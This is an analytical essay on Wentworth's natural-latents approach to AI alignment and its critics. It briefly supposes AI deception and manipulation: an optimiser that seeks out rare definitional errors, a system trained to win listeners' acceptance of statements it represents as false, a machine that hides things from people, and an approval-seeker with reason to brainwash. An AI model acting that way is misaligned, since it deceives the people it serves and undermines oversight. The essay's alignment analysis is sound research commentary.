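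The programme's history is another reason for caution. Wentworth defined abstraction by sets of queries in 2019, by information at a distance in 2021 and by repeated redrawing in 2022, before turning to natural latents. Replacing a definition can be progress, since mutual information is an improvement on correlation. The energy of a gas was an abstraction under several of these definitions, which suggests that they were all attempts to define the same thing, but the gas is a weak test because it was the example that guided them. The current definition is also fragile in a way that a true name shouldn't be, because a tiny change in an observer's probabilities can replace a million-bit natural latent with a constant.

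In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know what the next step will look like. One reader replied that they had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, and had grouped together things that linguists keep apart, such as a particular tree and the kind "tree". Another thought that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many different ideas. Both object that no single definition is likely to cover everything people do with concepts, though neither found a fault in the theorems.

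### Errors that averages hide

Even a perfect definition of "abstraction" might not tell us what people mean by "tree" or "honest". The approximate theorems limit errors only on average. Suppose Alice's latent for honesty and Bob's disagree about one answer in a million. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then tiny, at most about 0.00002 bits. But a machine that searches through ten million answers will come across about ten on which the latents disagree, and if those answers score highest, it will choose one of them almost every time.

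Small average errors give some protection against limited optimisation. If a machine draws n answers at random and picks the one it scores highest, each answer is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it was to come up in a single draw. If the definition fails for one answer in a million, a machine that draws 1,000 answers has at most a 0.1% chance of picking such an answer. This suggests that Wentworth's approach and a limit on optimisation work better together than alone, since smaller errors allow a longer search. But the bound assumes that the machine draws from the same distribution in which the researchers measured the errors, so it doesn't cover a machine that invents new kinds of answer.

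The choice of error measure also matters. A one-in-a-million disagreement adds about 21 times its probability to the conditional entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lorell used to repair the resampling proof, caps this contribution. That helps the proof but gives little weight to the rare events that an optimiser may seek out.

An exact natural latent has no exceptions among the cases the observers consider possible. But few real systems have one, and optimisation can create situations the observers considered impossible.

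### When circumstances change

Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and could fail when an insect appeared somewhere else. Insects and leaves usually appeared together in the training pictures, so a latent that stood for both would have been nearly redundant across the two halves of many pictures. Nothing in those pictures would have shown whether people used "insect" to mean the animal or the leaves.

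Honesty has the same difficulty. Suppose that in ordinary conversation three things always agree: whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether a careful listener accepts it. Their common value is an exact natural latent over the three. Then someone trains a machine to make listeners accept its statements. Listeners start to accept false statements that the machine internally represents as false, so the three no longer agree. We can't determine from the old latent which of them was honesty. Most people would choose the speaker's belief, but the data from ordinary conversation contained no reason to prefer it.

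Redundancy has a weakness as a basis for definitions. A latent is redundant because many different signs agree about it, and Goodhart's law concerns cases where such signs stop agreeing under optimisation.

Redundancy also offers some protection, because a forger has to change many signs at once. If eighteen of the twenty features of one of the island's beetles are typical of its kind, a forger must change nine of those eighteen to mislead someone who weighs all twenty, whereas changing one is enough to mislead someone who judges by that feature alone. A plastic tree may look real on camera, but it has no sap, roots or DNA. This protection works only if the machine's goal depends on all the signs, including those that are hard to check.

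### Mathematical and evaluative concepts

Some concepts don't seem to be natural latents over anything in particular. About one in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime, so we have 0.04 bits of uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen one is prime. Knowing the last digit removes about a seventh of that uncertainty, and knowing the first fifty digits removes almost none. "Prime" is therefore very far from redundant over the digits, yet anyone who studies numbers for long enough will probably need the concept. For one particular number, whether it is prime is a settled fact, so the answer has no entropy in probability theory, even if nobody has worked it out.

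Mutual information, Wentworth's own example of a true name, is a mathematical concept of this kind. One could look for it as a latent shared by many textbooks, but finding it there would show only that their writers use the concept, not why it holds up under optimisation. The theory of natural latents is meant to help find true names, but it doesn't yet explain why mutual information, the best example, is one.

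Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that the latents behind human language can be described without describing how the human brain learns. For example, "contaminate" implies someone who dislikes the result, and "salient" implies someone with limited attention. A speaker who calls a clumsy person "butterfingers" relies on the listener to draw an analogy. Wentworth called Byrnes's list some of the most useful criticism of the work in four years. He accepted the point for value-laden words and largely for analogies, but not for visual words such as "edge", because image networks also learn to detect edges.

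A reader of *The Plan 2025 Update* similarly suggested that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural concepts for people but less so for an AI with a different kind of mind. Such an AI could still learn these concepts to predict people, but it would be learning facts about human minds, and its version might become inaccurate as those minds changed.

### Pointing at what people value

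Wentworth's hope could be met even if some evaluative concepts aren't natural. He distinguishes human values as a whole from the things people care about, such as trees, friends and health. He once put the probability that those things are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but was less certain about human values. His quick test is whether people can usually tell what someone means from a few examples, without a formal definition. Human values pass this test, but because the listeners are human, the result is weak evidence about machines.

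If the hope is right, an AI system that models the world well will already contain the concepts that matter, and John Wentworth's plan is to redirect the system's search towards one of them. He doesn't expect a system to adopt such a goal by itself. He thought that just rewarding an AI for good behaviour had roughly a 10% chance of working, even though he expected the abstractions to be shared.

A system can have a concept without having it as a goal. Two chess players may think about the board in the same terms while each tries to beat the other. A machine that understands what people dislike could use this knowledge to hide things from them.

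Readers of the 2025 plan disagreed about whether anyone could redirect a system's search. One argued that values are spread untidily through a mind, so changing them precisely might be about as hard as writing a new mind. Another replied that people can plan for goals they don't have nearly as well as for their own, which suggests that planning is partly separate from wanting. The first reader became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but not about making a system keep human values as it develops.

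Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, shares Wentworth's hope, but in a 2023 review he called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". One of his complaints, similar to Erik and colleagues' about infinite limits, was that a central theorem did not apply to a world with finitely many windows. Work on natural latents has since resolved this problem.

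Soares's other main complaint still stands. Wentworth had tended to assume that if distant parts of a system share only a little information, a small summary of each part must capture what that part reveals about the shared information. Soares pointed out that this doesn't follow, and Wentworth agreed that it was a "great big gap". For example, suppose many instruments measure one unknown number, and their errors are independent and follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces huge outliers. The instruments share only that number, but no summary shorter than the full list of readings preserves everything the readings reveal about it.

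Natural latents avoid this gap by assumption, since the redundancy condition requires each part to reveal the latent. They don't explain why this is nearly true of so many things in the world, which is what Soares most wanted to know. Soares also expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. If so, natural abstractions may be useful for understanding an AI system without being enough to specify human values.

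Byrnes thinks the main difficulty is in designing reward functions. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, which describes his updated series on the subject, brain-like AI systems will have explicit reward functions, and designing them well is critical. In people, the cortex learns mostly from scratch, while older structures in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately supply the motives. On this view, a system could have an excellent concept of honesty and still not care about it, because its reward function never led it to. Byrnes also thinks that learning good latents from raw sensory data is most of the difficulty of building human-level AI, so he has misgivings about encouraging people to solve that problem.

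Byrnes also argues that stating what an AI should do is partly a moral question. A person's preferences come from genes and decades of experience, and some of these preferences contradict each other or are easy to manipulate. A machine that does whatever someone will approve of afterwards has a reason to brainwash them. Deciding which preferences should count is also a matter of preference, so Byrnes suspects, with low confidence, that even a good answer will be messy.

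Wentworth replied that things often look messy until someone finds the right description, as the biology of cells did to him when he was a student. The value of a nail is also complicated, but buyers don't need to define it. Competition between nail makers and their reputations produce good nails, and economists can describe mathematically how this works. Wentworth hopes for a similar pointer to human values, a simple procedure that produces the complicated answer. Steiner objected that markets produce good nails only under familiar conditions and would fail if the factory owner became too clever. Wentworth agreed that they would fail, but said that we can use the mathematics to work out in advance which conditions markets need. Nobody has yet written down a comparable procedure for human values, or the conditions under which it would fail.
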